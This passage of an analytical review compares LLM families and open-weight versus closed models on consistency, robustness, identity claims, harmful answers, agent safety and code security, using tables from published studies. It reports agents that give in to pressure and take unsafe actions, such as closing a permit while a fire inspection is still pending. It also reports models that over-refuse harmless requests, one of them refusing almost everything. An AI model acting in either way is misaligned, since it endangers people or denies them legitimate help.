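Each change is a fraction of the largest possible or expected change, so 0 means the rephrasing made no difference. In the table, "Wording" is BLEU, which counts the words and phrases two texts share. "Meaning" is BERTScore, which compares their meanings. "Mirroring" is whether the response copies surface features of the prompt, such as its length or tone.

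| Model | Wording | Meaning | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.087 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.085 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.64 | 0.097 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.62 | 0.084 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.84 | 0.178 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.112 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.090 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.52 | 0.080 | 0.44 |

The newest Gemma was the least stable of the eight models in both wording and meaning, while the newest Qwen was the most stable. The family averages for wording differ by only 0.06 (0.70 for Gemma and 0.64 for Qwen), but the newest models differ by 0.32, so the averages are of very little use for choosing between those two.

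Gemma 4's instability in meaning was also about twice that of its predecessors, so harmless changes in wording, where two correct answers share few phrases, don't fully explain its result.

Calculated from these scores, η² for wording is 0.15. Random families of the same sizes would average 0.29, so the scores provide no evidence of a family effect. Mirroring follows size more closely than family. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.55 and 0.59, and the three smallest between 0.32 and 0.35, whichever family they came from. (Results for the 7- and 8-billion models also varied much more from prompt to prompt.)

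Which model is more consistent can also depend on the dataset. Among the closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers varied less in meaning than Gemini 2.5 Flash's on SimpleQA Verified (0.068 versus 0.095) but more on Natural Questions (0.188 versus 0.112). The study included only one model from each closed developer, so it does not measure how much models within those families differ.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) found even larger changes between neighbouring versions. It tested whether indirect questioning could lead a model to misidentify itself, for example by claiming to be another company's product. Each of 16 models went through 90 or 120 conversations, and a judge model counted those in which the tested model made an outright false claim about its identity. Three families had two versions in the test.

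| Family | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 61% (K2.5) | 11% (K2.6) | −50 points |
| Qwen | 74% (3.5-Plus) | 14% (3.6-Plus) | −60 points |
| MiniMax | 82% (M2.5) | about 62% (M2.7) | about −20 points |

A family average would put Kimi at 36%, which describes neither version. The conversations came from running each of 9 or 12 prompts ten times, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent conversations would. But even if the ten runs of each prompt count as one observation, the drops for Kimi and Qwen are more than twice their standard errors.

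Krishna and Jain suggest, but did not test, that the developers trained the later versions to maintain their identity more firmly. If so, self-identification is an unusually easy trait to change, and other behaviour may be more stable across versions.

### How agent reliability varies with size

Agents can vary in more ways than models that only answer questions. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 closed models as agents, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026. The agents worked on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web pages and files, and on 26 customer-service tasks for an airline from a benchmark called τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times and computed

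consistency = (outcome + path + resources) ÷ 3

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², as described earlier, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Path consistency is the average of how closely runs match in the proportions of each kind of action and how closely they match in the order of actions. Resource consistency depends on how much the time and money used vary between runs. It is 1 if usage never varies and 0.37 if the standard deviation equals the mean.

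Robustness has three parts as well:

robustness = (tool failures + changed environment + reworded prompts) ÷ 3

Each part is the ratio described earlier, accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy. The researchers tested tool failures by making a fifth of the calls to outside tools fail, though some recovered on a retry. They tested changes to the environment by altering details such as date formats and the names of data fields, and they tested changes to the prompts by using five rewordings of each task.

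The overall score also includes predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Overall reliability is the average of three scores, and outcome consistency is one of three equally weighted parts of one of those scores, so it makes up a ninth of the total. If an agent's outcome consistency fell from 0.8 to 0.4, its overall reliability would drop by only about 0.04.

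Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust but often less consistent, though still more reliable on average. Models differed in robustness mainly when prompts were reworded, since nearly all of them handled tool failures and changed environments well. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

The formula for outcome consistency may also contribute, since it rewards reliable failure. Suppose a compact model succeeds in all five runs on 40 of 100 tasks and fails in all five on the other 60. Its accuracy is 40% and its outcome consistency is a perfect 1. A flagship succeeds every time on the same 40 tasks and in four runs out of five on the rest. Its accuracy is 88%, but its outcome consistency is only

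0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.62

The flagship is at least as good on every task but still looks much less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues describe a related effect on GAIA, where some models became more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because their low accuracy there made them fail consistently. This effect can't explain the other two parts of the score, which compare the agents' actions and costs.

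The study uses product tiers to compare models by size because the developers do not publish the sizes. Models in the smallest tier also tend to be older, since three of the five date from 2024, compared with two of the other ten. Some of the apparent benefit of size for robustness could therefore come from newer training.

Results for older open-weight models were similarly mixed. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan et al.), which tested models from 2024, found that size did not reliably predict either accuracy or consistency. Its smallest model, for example, was highly consistent. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they suggest that the pattern isn't confined to agents or closed models.

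If size pushes robustness and consistency in opposite directions, a family average can hide both effects. In this invented example, the flagship is more robust and the compact model is more consistent:

| | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Compact | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Family average | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

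Both models have the same overall score, and the family average doesn't describe either one. A company that automates refunds might prefer the compact model, because two customers with the same request are more likely to get the same result. A service whose users phrase their requests in many different ways might prefer the flagship.

Rabanser and colleagues report that models from the three developers have similar overall reliability and conclude that the whole industry has reached a plateau. That may be true of the overall score, but models with similar overall scores can have quite different component scores. For example, Claude models' confidence matched their actual success more closely than other models' did, though on τ-bench this advantage was modest and limited to the newer Claude models.

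### Developer or release?

Studies that published scores for each model can be compared on a single scale. For each property, the table gives three values: the measured η², the average η² for randomly formed families of the same sizes, and the corrected η². A corrected value below 0 means that the families differ no more than random groups would.

| Property | Models (families) | η² | Random average | Corrected η² |
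|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness of moral ratings | 15 (6) | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Effect of persona on moral ratings | 15 (6) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Change in meaning after rephrasing | 8 (3) | 0.22 | 0.29 | below 0 |
| Change in wording after rephrasing | 8 (3) | 0.15 | 0.29 | below 0 |
| False claims of identity | 6 (3) | 0.31 | 0.40 | below 0 |

Consistency across repeated runs seems the property most likely to depend on the developer. The effect is very large and remains after correction, but it comes from one questionnaire at one temperature. It is uncertain whether it extends to longer tasks, because the agents' consistency often changed with model size. Developers may also differ in how well their models' confidence matches their success, where Claude did best, and in how much effort their agents put into hard tasks. Rabanser and colleagues report that Gemini and many Claude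 models took far more actions on hard tasks.

Stability under rephrasing and self-identification seem to depend more on the individual release than on the family. The evidence against a family effect is weak, though, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only six or eight models. The large differences between particular versions of Kimi and Qwen are more convincing. Whatever the true η² is, one version's results were clearly a poor predictor of the next version's.

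Accuracy rose steadily with release date on both agent benchmarks, so an average over two years of a developer's models mostly reflects how many old ones it includes. Families also differ in violation rates and in the security of the code they write, but differences in model size and age complicate these comparisons too.

The contrast between the top and bottom of the table may be due more to how each study chose its families than to the properties measured. Costa and colleagues mostly compared models from one generation of a family, Omar and colleagues mixed sizes and generations, and the three pairs in Krishna and Jain's study were all successive versions. A developer's methods at a given time could make its models alike in many respects, and all of these could change together in the next release. Testing this would require measuring several sizes from several generations of each family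 in the same way.

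## Do closed models still look safer when group averages are broken down?

Developer type is a much coarser grouping than family. The closed models in a single benchmark may come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train their models separately, and the open-weight group usually mixes even more developers. Closed models still have the better average in most comparisons, on safety and on other properties, but how well that average predicts a particular model's result varies a lot between properties.

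### Accuracy

"If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually implies that not mowing means no money, but "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" doesn't imply that there is no pizza if you aren't hungry. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 models draw such inferences in English, Spanish, Catalan and Italian. Each language had 36 control items with straightforward answers and 18 critical items, which stated that the condition was false (the lawn had not been mowed) and asked whether the rest of the sentence was true.

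The 11 closed models averaged 66.8% and the 14 open ones 62.6%. Morosi and colleagues analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates general effects while allowing each language model and each item its own baseline. Adding whether a language model was open or closed did not significantly improve the regression's fit (χ²(1) = 0.307, p = 0.58). If openness made no difference, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large more than half the time.

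Both the highest and the lowest score belong to open models. Llama 3.3 70B got 83.3% and DistilBERT, a small question-answering model that predates ChatGPT, got 0%. If every model counts equally, leaving out DistilBERT raises the open average to

62.6 × 14 ÷ 13 = 67.4%

which is slightly above the closed average. The group figure therefore doesn't survive the removal of a single model that few people would consider using today.

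The two groups have similar averages, but they also make different kinds of mistakes. By Morosi and colleagues' classification, 8 of the 11 closed models but only 4 of the 14 open ones followed formal logic, under which a false condition doesn't determine whether the rest of the sentence is true. A model that did this perfectly would pass the controls and fail every critical item, scoring 36 ÷ 54 = 66.7%. Another eight models, six of them open, read every "if" as "only if", which is right for the lawn example and wrong for the pizza example. That strategy can score up to 83.3%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the usual human reading, so GPT-5 did badly partly because it followed formal logic strictly.

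### Robustness

Closed models have a much clearer lead when irrelevant text is added to a question. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models 2,904 practice questions for the American neurosurgery board exam. They took a medical term from one of the wrong options and had GPT-4o use it in an irrelevant sentence, such as "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". They added the sentence to the question and tested the models again.

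| Group | Models | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 6 | 1.4% to 6.7% |
| General open-weight | 19 | 5.6% to 20.4% |

The advantage of closed models here largely holds when the group averages are broken down. The two groups' ranges overlap only between 5.6% and 6.7%, so the most robust general open-weight models did about as well as the least robust closed ones. The difference between the group means was statistically significant (p = 0.0001), and closed models lost significantly less in nine of the exam's twelve topics.

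The closed models' advantage does not extend to the three open-weight models fine-tuned for medicine. Vishwanath and colleagues write in their summary that both general-purpose and medical open models declined more than closed ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for the general-purpose models. Three medical models are too few to show much either way.

Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less when a distraction was added (a rank correlation of −0.66), and the closed models had the highest original scores. A more capable open-weight model might therefore have lost as little as the closed models did. The study is from 2025 and used only one type of distraction, so the gap may differ in size for current models or for the messier text in real patient records.

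### Consistency

Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about consistency, largely because they measure different things. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models the same 150 factual questions in English and 30 other languages. They translated the answers into English and scored how much information each shared with the original English answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

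The four closed models averaged 0.65 and the eight open-weight models 0.46. Every closed model scored higher than every open-weight one. The closed models ranged from 0.62 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.68 (GPT-4o), and the best open-weight model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 0.59.

The gap between closed and open-weight models varies considerably by language. The group averages differ by 0.11 for languages in Latin script and by 0.33 for those in Indic scripts, such as Hindi and Tamil. This is partly because some open-weight models were never meant to cover all 30 languages. Aya Expanse 8B, for example, scored 0.56 on the languages its developer trained it for and 0.09 on the rest. A company that serves customers in French and Spanish would learn little from an average that includes Gujarati.

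Gupta and colleagues also gave the models 100 posts from people looking for emotional support and checked whether the replies expressed the same kinds of empathy in each language as in English. Closed models again had the better average (0.71 to 0.58), but this time the groups overlapped. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, scored 0.67, ahead of both Gemini models (0.65 and 0.60).

In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) studied repeated outputs in a single language. They had 12 models each write ten clinical notes for each of 112 role-played consultations, at settings meant to minimise randomness. For each model, they measured how often two notes were identical, how similar the notes were in meaning, and how close they were to an expert's note.

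Claude 3.5 Haiku produced identical notes 100% of the time and the other three closed models 0% of the time, so the closed average of 25% matches no individual model. The open-weight models ranged from 4% to 100%, with an average of 52%.

Carandang and colleagues rank two open-weight models first and second overall, on the combination of similar meaning and closeness to the expert's note. Haiku is only just behind them:

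| Model | Similarity in meaning | Closeness to expert's note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 85.9 |
| Mistral Small | 100 | 85.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.4 | 87.3 |

The top three differ by 0.3 points, while each model's closeness score typically varied by a point or more from one consultation to another. Closed models did better on closeness alone, averaging 86.6 to the open-weight models' 84.5. The study shows that some open-weight models can match closed ones at this task, but not that open-weight models are better in general. The finding matters to hospitals that want to run a model on their own computers to protect patient data.

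### Harmful output

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed safety comparison. It tested 31 systems on 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines, including chemistry, medicine and law. The comparison covers the 19 ordinary language models, 8 open-weight and 11 closed, and leaves out the research agents and specialised science models.

Each response receives a harm score:

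harm = severity × answered × (executability + new risk) ÷ 8

Severity is a rating of the question from 1 to 5. "Answered" is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. Executability (how usable the instructions are) and new risk (how much the answer adds to what is already easy to find) are each rated from 1 to 4. An answer to a question of severity 4 with ratings of 3 and 2 scores 4 × (3 + 2) ÷ 8 = 2.5.

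The table gives the average for each group, with the lowest and highest model in brackets. The last row, the over-refusal rate, comes from a separate set of 600 harmless questions.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 1.414 (0.669–1.818) | 0.936 (0.597–1.571) |
| Refused hazardous questions | 44.0% (12.5–74.4%) | 58.2% (17.5–82.2%) |
| Harm when the model answers | 2.626 (2.073–3.129) | 2.491 (1.783–3.424) |
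| Refused harmless questions | 23.9% (6.8–54.7%) | 32.8% (8.8–74.8%) |

Closed models cause about a third less harm on average, mostly because they refuse more often. The group averages give a rough split of the 0.478 gap. Open-weight models answer 56.0% of hazardous questions and closed models 41.8%, so

part due to refusals = (0.560 − 0.418) × 2.559 = 0.363

part due to harm per answer = (2.626 − 2.491) × 0.489 = 0.066

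where 2.559 is the average harm per answer for the two groups and 0.489 is their average answer rate. Refusals account for about three quarters of the gap and the content of the answers for about a seventh. The remaining tenth arises because models with more harmful answers also tend to refuse more, and this pattern is stronger in the closed group.

The closed models averaged 58.2% refusals and 2.491 harm per answer, which describes at least four of them poorly. Grok 4.1 Fast and o3 refused more than 81% of hazardous questions, but when they did answer, their answers were the most harmful of all 19 models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused fewer than 19% and gave the least harmful answers.

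The two groups' scores also overlap. The open-weight Qwen3.5-397B had a lower overall harm score than 8 of the 11 closed models, and the closed GPT-5.2 had a higher score than half the open-weight models.

Harm per answer compares models on different sets of questions, since o3 answered only 18% of the questions and Llama 4 Scout answered 87.5%. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, is also one of the open-weight models tested. For 17 of the 19 models, the published harm per answer is slightly higher than the formula could produce from the published average ratings, even if every question had the maximum severity. This makes the absolute scale doubtful, but it probably affects comparisons between models less.

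Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, found a much smaller difference on text. Closed models had an average safety rate of 0.7262 and open-weight models 0.7162. The gap is 1.0 percentage point, or 1.4% of the open-weight score, which is the figure the paper reports. Its safety average is also broader, because it includes tests of whether models spot or produce false statements as well as tests with harmful requests.

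For text, the average scores of open-weight and closed models differ by far less than the 17 points that separate the top and bottom tiers of models. Zhang and colleagues name the Qwen3 and Claude series as typical of the top tier and Kimi and Gemini Flash as typical of the bottom one, so both tiers mix open-weight and closed models.

Closed models scored higher when the prompts included images (0.6000 to 0.5450), and they led in all six risk categories. The tiers are also less mixed. The open-weight Qwen3-VL shares the top tier with GPT-5.2, but the second-tier examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are both closed, and the bottom-tier examples, Llama 4 and Kimi-VL, are both open-weight. The closed models' average advantage is therefore also visible among individual models, although it wouldn't justify ruling out every open-weight model.

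Agents can do harm through their actions as well as their words. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models control of simulated office tools and had another model press them to cut corners for up to four turns. In one scenario, a user urges the agent to close a building permit although the fire inspection is still pending. The agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of more than 25,000 episodes.

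Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, had the highest unsafe rate, above 80%. Two closed models, Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were above 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both below 10%, and the next safest was GLM-5.1, an open-weight model. Jia and colleagues conclude that openness alone doesn't explain how safe a model is.

That is right, but it doesn't settle whether closed models are safer on average. The paper gives no average for either group, and two closed models below 10% would pull the closed average down considerably. Closed models could easily be safer on average even with the mixture the paper describes.

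### A real difference can still be a poor guide

Li and colleagues go further and call the open–closed distinction "a poor predictor of safety" because models vary so much within each group. That variation does make it harder to predict a model's safety from its group, but the difference between the averages can still be real.

Suppose that closed models have an average safety score of 75 and open-weight models 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If a benchmark tested 200 unrelated models of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be

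10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1 point

so the 5-point gap would be five standard errors from zero and almost certainly real. But a closed model picked at random would beat a random open-weight one only about 64% of the time, and openness would account for only about 6% of the variance. Testing more models would pin down the gap more exactly without making openness any better at predicting the score of a single model.

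Three of the studies published scores from which the same two measures of predictive value can be calculated. The first is the percentage of all possible pairs of one closed and one open-weight model in which the closed model does better, with ties counted as half; 50% would be no better than a coin toss. The second is the corrected η², the share of the variance in scores that lies between the open-weight and closed groups.

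| Measure | Study | Closed model does better | Corrected η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information shared across languages | Gupta and colleagues | 100% | 0.60 |
| Closeness to expert's clinical note | Carandang and colleagues | 88% | 0.22 |
| Empathy shared across languages | Gupta and colleagues | 83% | 0.31 |
| Overall harm | Li and colleagues | 83% | 0.27 |
| Refusal of hazardous questions | Li and colleagues | 70% | 0.05 |
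| Harm when the model answers | Li and colleagues | 63% | below 0 |
| Same meaning in repeated notes | Carandang and colleagues | 38% | below 0 |

Calling a model's open-weight or closed status a "poor predictor" of overall harm is too strong. The closed model had the lower harm score in 73 of 88 pairs of one closed and one open-weight model. A simple t-test puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 2%, although it treats the 19 models as independent and several are related. Knowing whether a model is open-weight or closed modestly reduces the typical error in guessing its harm score, from 0.43 to 0.37, and leaves 73% of the variance unexplained.

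The claim is correct for harm per answer. Whether a model is open or closed predicts its harm per answer barely better than chance, and the two groups differ no more than randomly chosen groups would.

Whether a model is open or closed predicts its overall harm better than it predicts how often the model refuses or how harmful its answers are. The closed models that seldom refuse, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, give relatively harmless answers, and the closed models whose answers are most harmful refuse most of the time. Because closed models rarely have both weaknesses, their overall scores are closer together than one would expect from their refusal rates or their answers alone.

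### What a buyer, a regulator and a researcher can conclude

A buyer choosing between models that have already been tested should ignore the group average. In *SciHazard*, the average favours closed models for a science assistant, but Qwen3.5-397B has less than half the overall harm score of GPT-5.4 (0.669 versus 1.440) and refuses slightly fewer harmless questions (21.8% versus 26.0%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 also has a fairly low harm score, but it refuses 74.8% of harmless questions, which would make it useless to many laboratories. The group average is more helpful for a model with no published results, where it gives a reasonable first guess until the buyer can test the model.

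Regulators often have to make rules for a whole class of models, so the difference in means matters more to them. Suppose a regulator wanted extra checks on any model with a *SciHazard* score above 1.2, an arbitrary limit that falls in a gap between the models' scores. Six of the 8 open-weight models and 2 of the 11 closed ones exceed it. A rule that applied to all open-weight models and no closed ones would be right for 15 of the 19. It would require unnecessary checks on the two Qwen3.5 models and miss GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

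Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how easily the regulator could test models directly. For deliberate misuse, the most harmful model available may matter more than any average. How easily its safeguards can be removed may also matter more, and none of these scores measure that.

In *SciHazard*, the split between refusals and answers shows that any explanation of the difference in means has to account mainly for how often models refuse. Researchers can also use the individual scores to check how much the result depends on the choice of models. Leaving out the two Llama models, which have the two highest harm scores among the 19, lowers the open-weight average from 1.41 to 1.28. The closed models still have a lower average harm score, but the gap shrinks by more than a quarter. The same kind of check would be worth running on the hospital-robot study,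 where the gap between groups is far wider.

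## Does the gap come from openness, or from size, age and the choice of families?

Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot study found a much wider gap than most comparisons of open-weight and closed models, with median violation rates of 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for closed ones. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of only one point in their text tests and concluded that defences for text are fairly mature in both groups. The two studies' tasks differ too much for this contrast to reveal a cause. However, Nakao and Takemoto also report how violation rates vary with family, size and release date, so readers can check what else separates the 46 open-weight models from the 26 closed ones.

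### What each group contains

| Family | Type | Mean violation rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Closed | 13.5% | 5.9 |
| Gemini | Closed | 28.0% | 8.0 |
| GPT | Closed | 36.9% | 21.1 |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 63.4% | 18.9 |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 64.4% | 25.3 |
| Llama | Open-weight | 80.7% | 11.1 |

DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi supply the remaining open-weight models. Claude and Gemini have seven models each, which leaves 12 for GPT, so the closed models average 28.2%. All 72 models together average 54.4%, so the open-weight models average 69.2%. The gap between the means is 41 points, compared with 49 points between the medians.

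This gap doesn't depend much on how many models each family contributes. Llama has 17 models and the highest mean, but leaving it out lowers the open-weight average only to 62.5%. If each of the six families in the table counts once, the average is 69.5% for open-weight families and 26.1% for the others, a gap of 43 points with a standard error of about 9. Families differ a good deal, but chance differences among six families would rarely produce a gap that large.

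The groups also differ in age. Meta released all three Llama series in the study (3, 3.1 and 3.2) in 2024, and the study leaves out Llama 4. The oldest Gemini model dates from March 2025 and the oldest Claude from May 2025. Only GPT includes a model from the beginning of 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its violation rate of 93.3% is worse than the Llama average. The other 11 GPT models average 31.8%, and leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo lowers the standard deviation from 21 points to about 12.

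The open-weight and closed models probably differ in size as well. The open-weight models range from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their closed models, but probably none of them sells access to a model as small as 0.6 billion.

Of the 46 open-weight models, 14 are medical fine-tunes. Medical training made little difference on average. The fine-tuned models had violation rates 3.4 points lower than the general models they came from, and only half of the 14 improved (p = 0.451). But each fine-tune gives the general model it came from extra weight in the open-weight average, and those general models all belong to older series: Llama 3 and 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The study has no fine-tunes of Qwen 3.5 or Gemma 4, and the closed group has no medical fine-tunes.

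### What size and release date explain

Nakao and Takemoto used a mixed-effects model to separate the influence of size, release date and family among the open-weight models. In percentage points, the fitted equation is

violation rate = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × date + family + error

Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and both size and release date are measured in standard deviations above or below the average of the open-weight models. "Family" adjusts all the models in a family up or down by the same amount. A model of average size that came out one standard deviation later than average has a predicted violation rate of 56.2%. If it is also one standard deviation larger, the prediction falls to 45.7%.

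Size and age both have clear effects (p < 0.001), and together they account for roughly half of the variance among the open-weight models. A second regression used the 12,150 individual responses instead of the models' averages and gave a similar result. A model one standard deviation newer had half the odds of a violation, and a model one standard deviation larger had 46% lower odds.

Llama's mean was 17 points above Qwen's before adjustment, but once a regression accounted for each model's size and age, the estimated variance between families was zero. Nakao and Takemoto conclude that age and size largely explain the differences among open-weight families, but they warn that this rests on only four families.

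Age and family are also hard to tell apart for more than a third of the models in the regression, because the Llama models in it all date from 2024. If Meta's safety training was weaker than its competitors', much of that weakness could appear in the regression as an effect of age. Nakao and Takemoto note that even Llama models with 70 billion parameters had high violation rates, and suggest that training matters more than size. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, also from 2024, give some basis for comparison, but testing newer Llama models would be more informative.

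The regression can't be extended to the closed models because their sizes are secret. For it to predict the closed average of 28.2%, a model would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations above the open-weight average in both size and release date. Some closed flagships may well be that large, but most of the cheaper closed models probably aren't. The regression also leaves out DeepSeek V3.2, the largest open-weight model in the study, because the rules excluded families with a single member.

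Release dates are available for both groups, and newer models had lower violation rates in each (the rank correlation was −0.463 for open-weight models and −0.403 for closed ones). The fitted trend lines are roughly parallel, and the closed line is lower throughout, so the closed models' later release dates explain only part of the gap.

But two models released on the same day may not be equally capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. By a rough calculation, a full year's lag could account for about half of the 41-point gap. The open-weight models came out over about two years. If their release dates were evenly spread, one standard deviation would be about 7 months, so 13 points per standard deviation would be about 22 points per year. This calculation assumes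 that safety lags as far behind as capability does, which nobody has established.

Some hospitals can't send patient data to an outside company, and Nakao and Takemoto point out that the models these hospitals can run themselves have the highest violation rates. That is true of open-weight models as a group, but a hospital choosing a model today could avoid the small and old ones. A model one standard deviation above average in both size and date has a predicted violation rate of 45.7%, which is well below the open-weight median but still almost twice the closed median.

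Hospitals can't easily fix the worst models with a better prompt, either. In the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, prompt reminders to behave responsibly lowered their average rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One of them, MedGemma 4B, began refusing almost everything, and its over-refusal rate rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

### A trade-off inside the families

The pooled results give little support to another possible explanation, that closed models have low violation rates because they refuse more requests of every kind. Over-refusal averaged 11.9% and had practically no correlation with the violation rate across the 72 models (ρ = −0.099, p = 0.408).

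Within two of the closed families, however, the correlation was strong:

| Models | Number | Correlation of violation and over-refusal | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | −0.099 | 0.408 |
| Claude | 7 | −0.893 | 0.007 |
| Gemini | 7 | −0.821 | 0.023 |

Among the Claude and Gemini models, those with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions. Such refusals seem to have become more common over time in Claude models and less common in Gemini models. The newest Claude models had unusually high over-refusal rates (33.5% for Opus 4.6 and 25.9% for Sonnet 4.6). The older Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro refused 46.3% and 34.4% of harmless instructions, and later Gemini releases refused far fewer.

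A likely explanation is that models differ both in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones and in how cautious they are. Telling them apart better lowers both violations and over-refusal, while more caution lowers violations but raises over-refusal. Models from one developer may be similarly good at telling requests apart, which makes differences in caution easier to see. Across developers, the two kinds of difference can cancel out. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, did badly on both measures, with the highest over-refusal rate in the study (57.0%) and a violation rate above 60%.

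This might also help explain why Al Hasan and Biswas found no correlation between the two rates in a pooled set of 21 open-weight models. Still, seven models per family is very few, and Nakao and Takemoto looked within these families only after noticing a pattern in the results. They report no such correlation, strong or weak, for the other families.

Some of the closed models with the lowest violation rates refuse a quarter or a third of harmless instructions, which complicates the comparison with open-weight models. Restricting the comparison to the 44 models that refuse fewer than 10% of harmless instructions would show how much of the closed models' lead remains.

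### One family standing for all open-weight models

Studies of code security show a different problem, in which a single model family represents a whole group. Two of them use *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark of 119 programming tasks in five languages. In each task, the model receives the beginning of a program and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. One test checks whether the program works, and another attacks it with an input designed to exploit one of 31 known types of weakness. The instructions don't mention security, so the benchmark measures how secure the code is when the programmer doesn't ask for security.

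Both studies measure the functionality-security gap:

gap = func@k − func-sec@k

Here func@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task produces a working program, and func-sec@k is the chance that at least one produces a program that works and also withstands the attack. Both are averages over all tasks. If p of a model's n programs for a task pass, the chance that at least one of k passes is

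1 − C(n − p, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k fail.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a task. Of these, 80 work, and 50 of those 80 are also secure. With one attempt, the gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, which is the share of programs that work but are insecure. With 50 attempts, the model is almost certain to produce at least one program that works and is secure, so the gap is close to 0. A gap that remains after 50 attempts comes from tasks that the model can complete but almost never completes securely.

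In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) followed four successive versions of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They collected ten programs per task from each model and calculated the gap for ten attempts.

| Family | First and last version | Change in gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 | −21.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5, 4.5 | −12.9 points | 17.7 points |
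| Llama | 3, 4 Scout | −1.9 points (not significant) | 25.2 points |

Cannavale and colleagues conclude that closed models are improving slowly and that open-weight models are stagnating. But GPT and Claude improved faster than "slowly" suggests. Their summary figure of about 5 points for closed models matches only the first upgrade in each family, and later versions improved much more.

The conclusion about open-weight models depends entirely on Llama, and the comparison puts Llama at a disadvantage in two ways. First, its last version is from early 2025, while the last Claude and GPT versions are from September and December of that year. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, had narrowed its gap by only 5.9 points, and more than half of Claude's improvement came with the next version. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because GPT-4.1 had already narrowed its gap by 14.4 points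 in April 2025.

Second, the Llama versions differ in tier. The first three have 70 billion parameters, but the fourth is Scout, the smallest Llama 4 model. Cannavale and colleagues chose it because the largest was too big for their computers and the middle one wasn't available. For Claude, they used a single tier to avoid mixing the effects of size and version.

"Stagnation" is also a strong word for a result that is merely not significant. The change of −1.9 points has a p-value of 0.430, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 6.6-point narrowing to a 2.8-point widening.

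Cannavale and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other model families, such as DeepSeek, but call their selection a reliable proxy for the field's general direction.

### Five open-weight families instead of one

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested this. They ran the same benchmark on 32 models from seven families, five of them open-weight, and collected 100 programs per task from each model, or 380,800 in all. Each family has three successive releases, called stages. They left out Claude and Llama because the earlier study had covered them.

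The table gives the change in the gap from the first flagship to the newest. The months come from the models' release dates.

| Family | Type | Months | Change, one attempt | Change, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | 26 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| Google | Closed | 24 | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 16 | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | Open-weight | 5 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
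| Qwen | Open-weight | 10 | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
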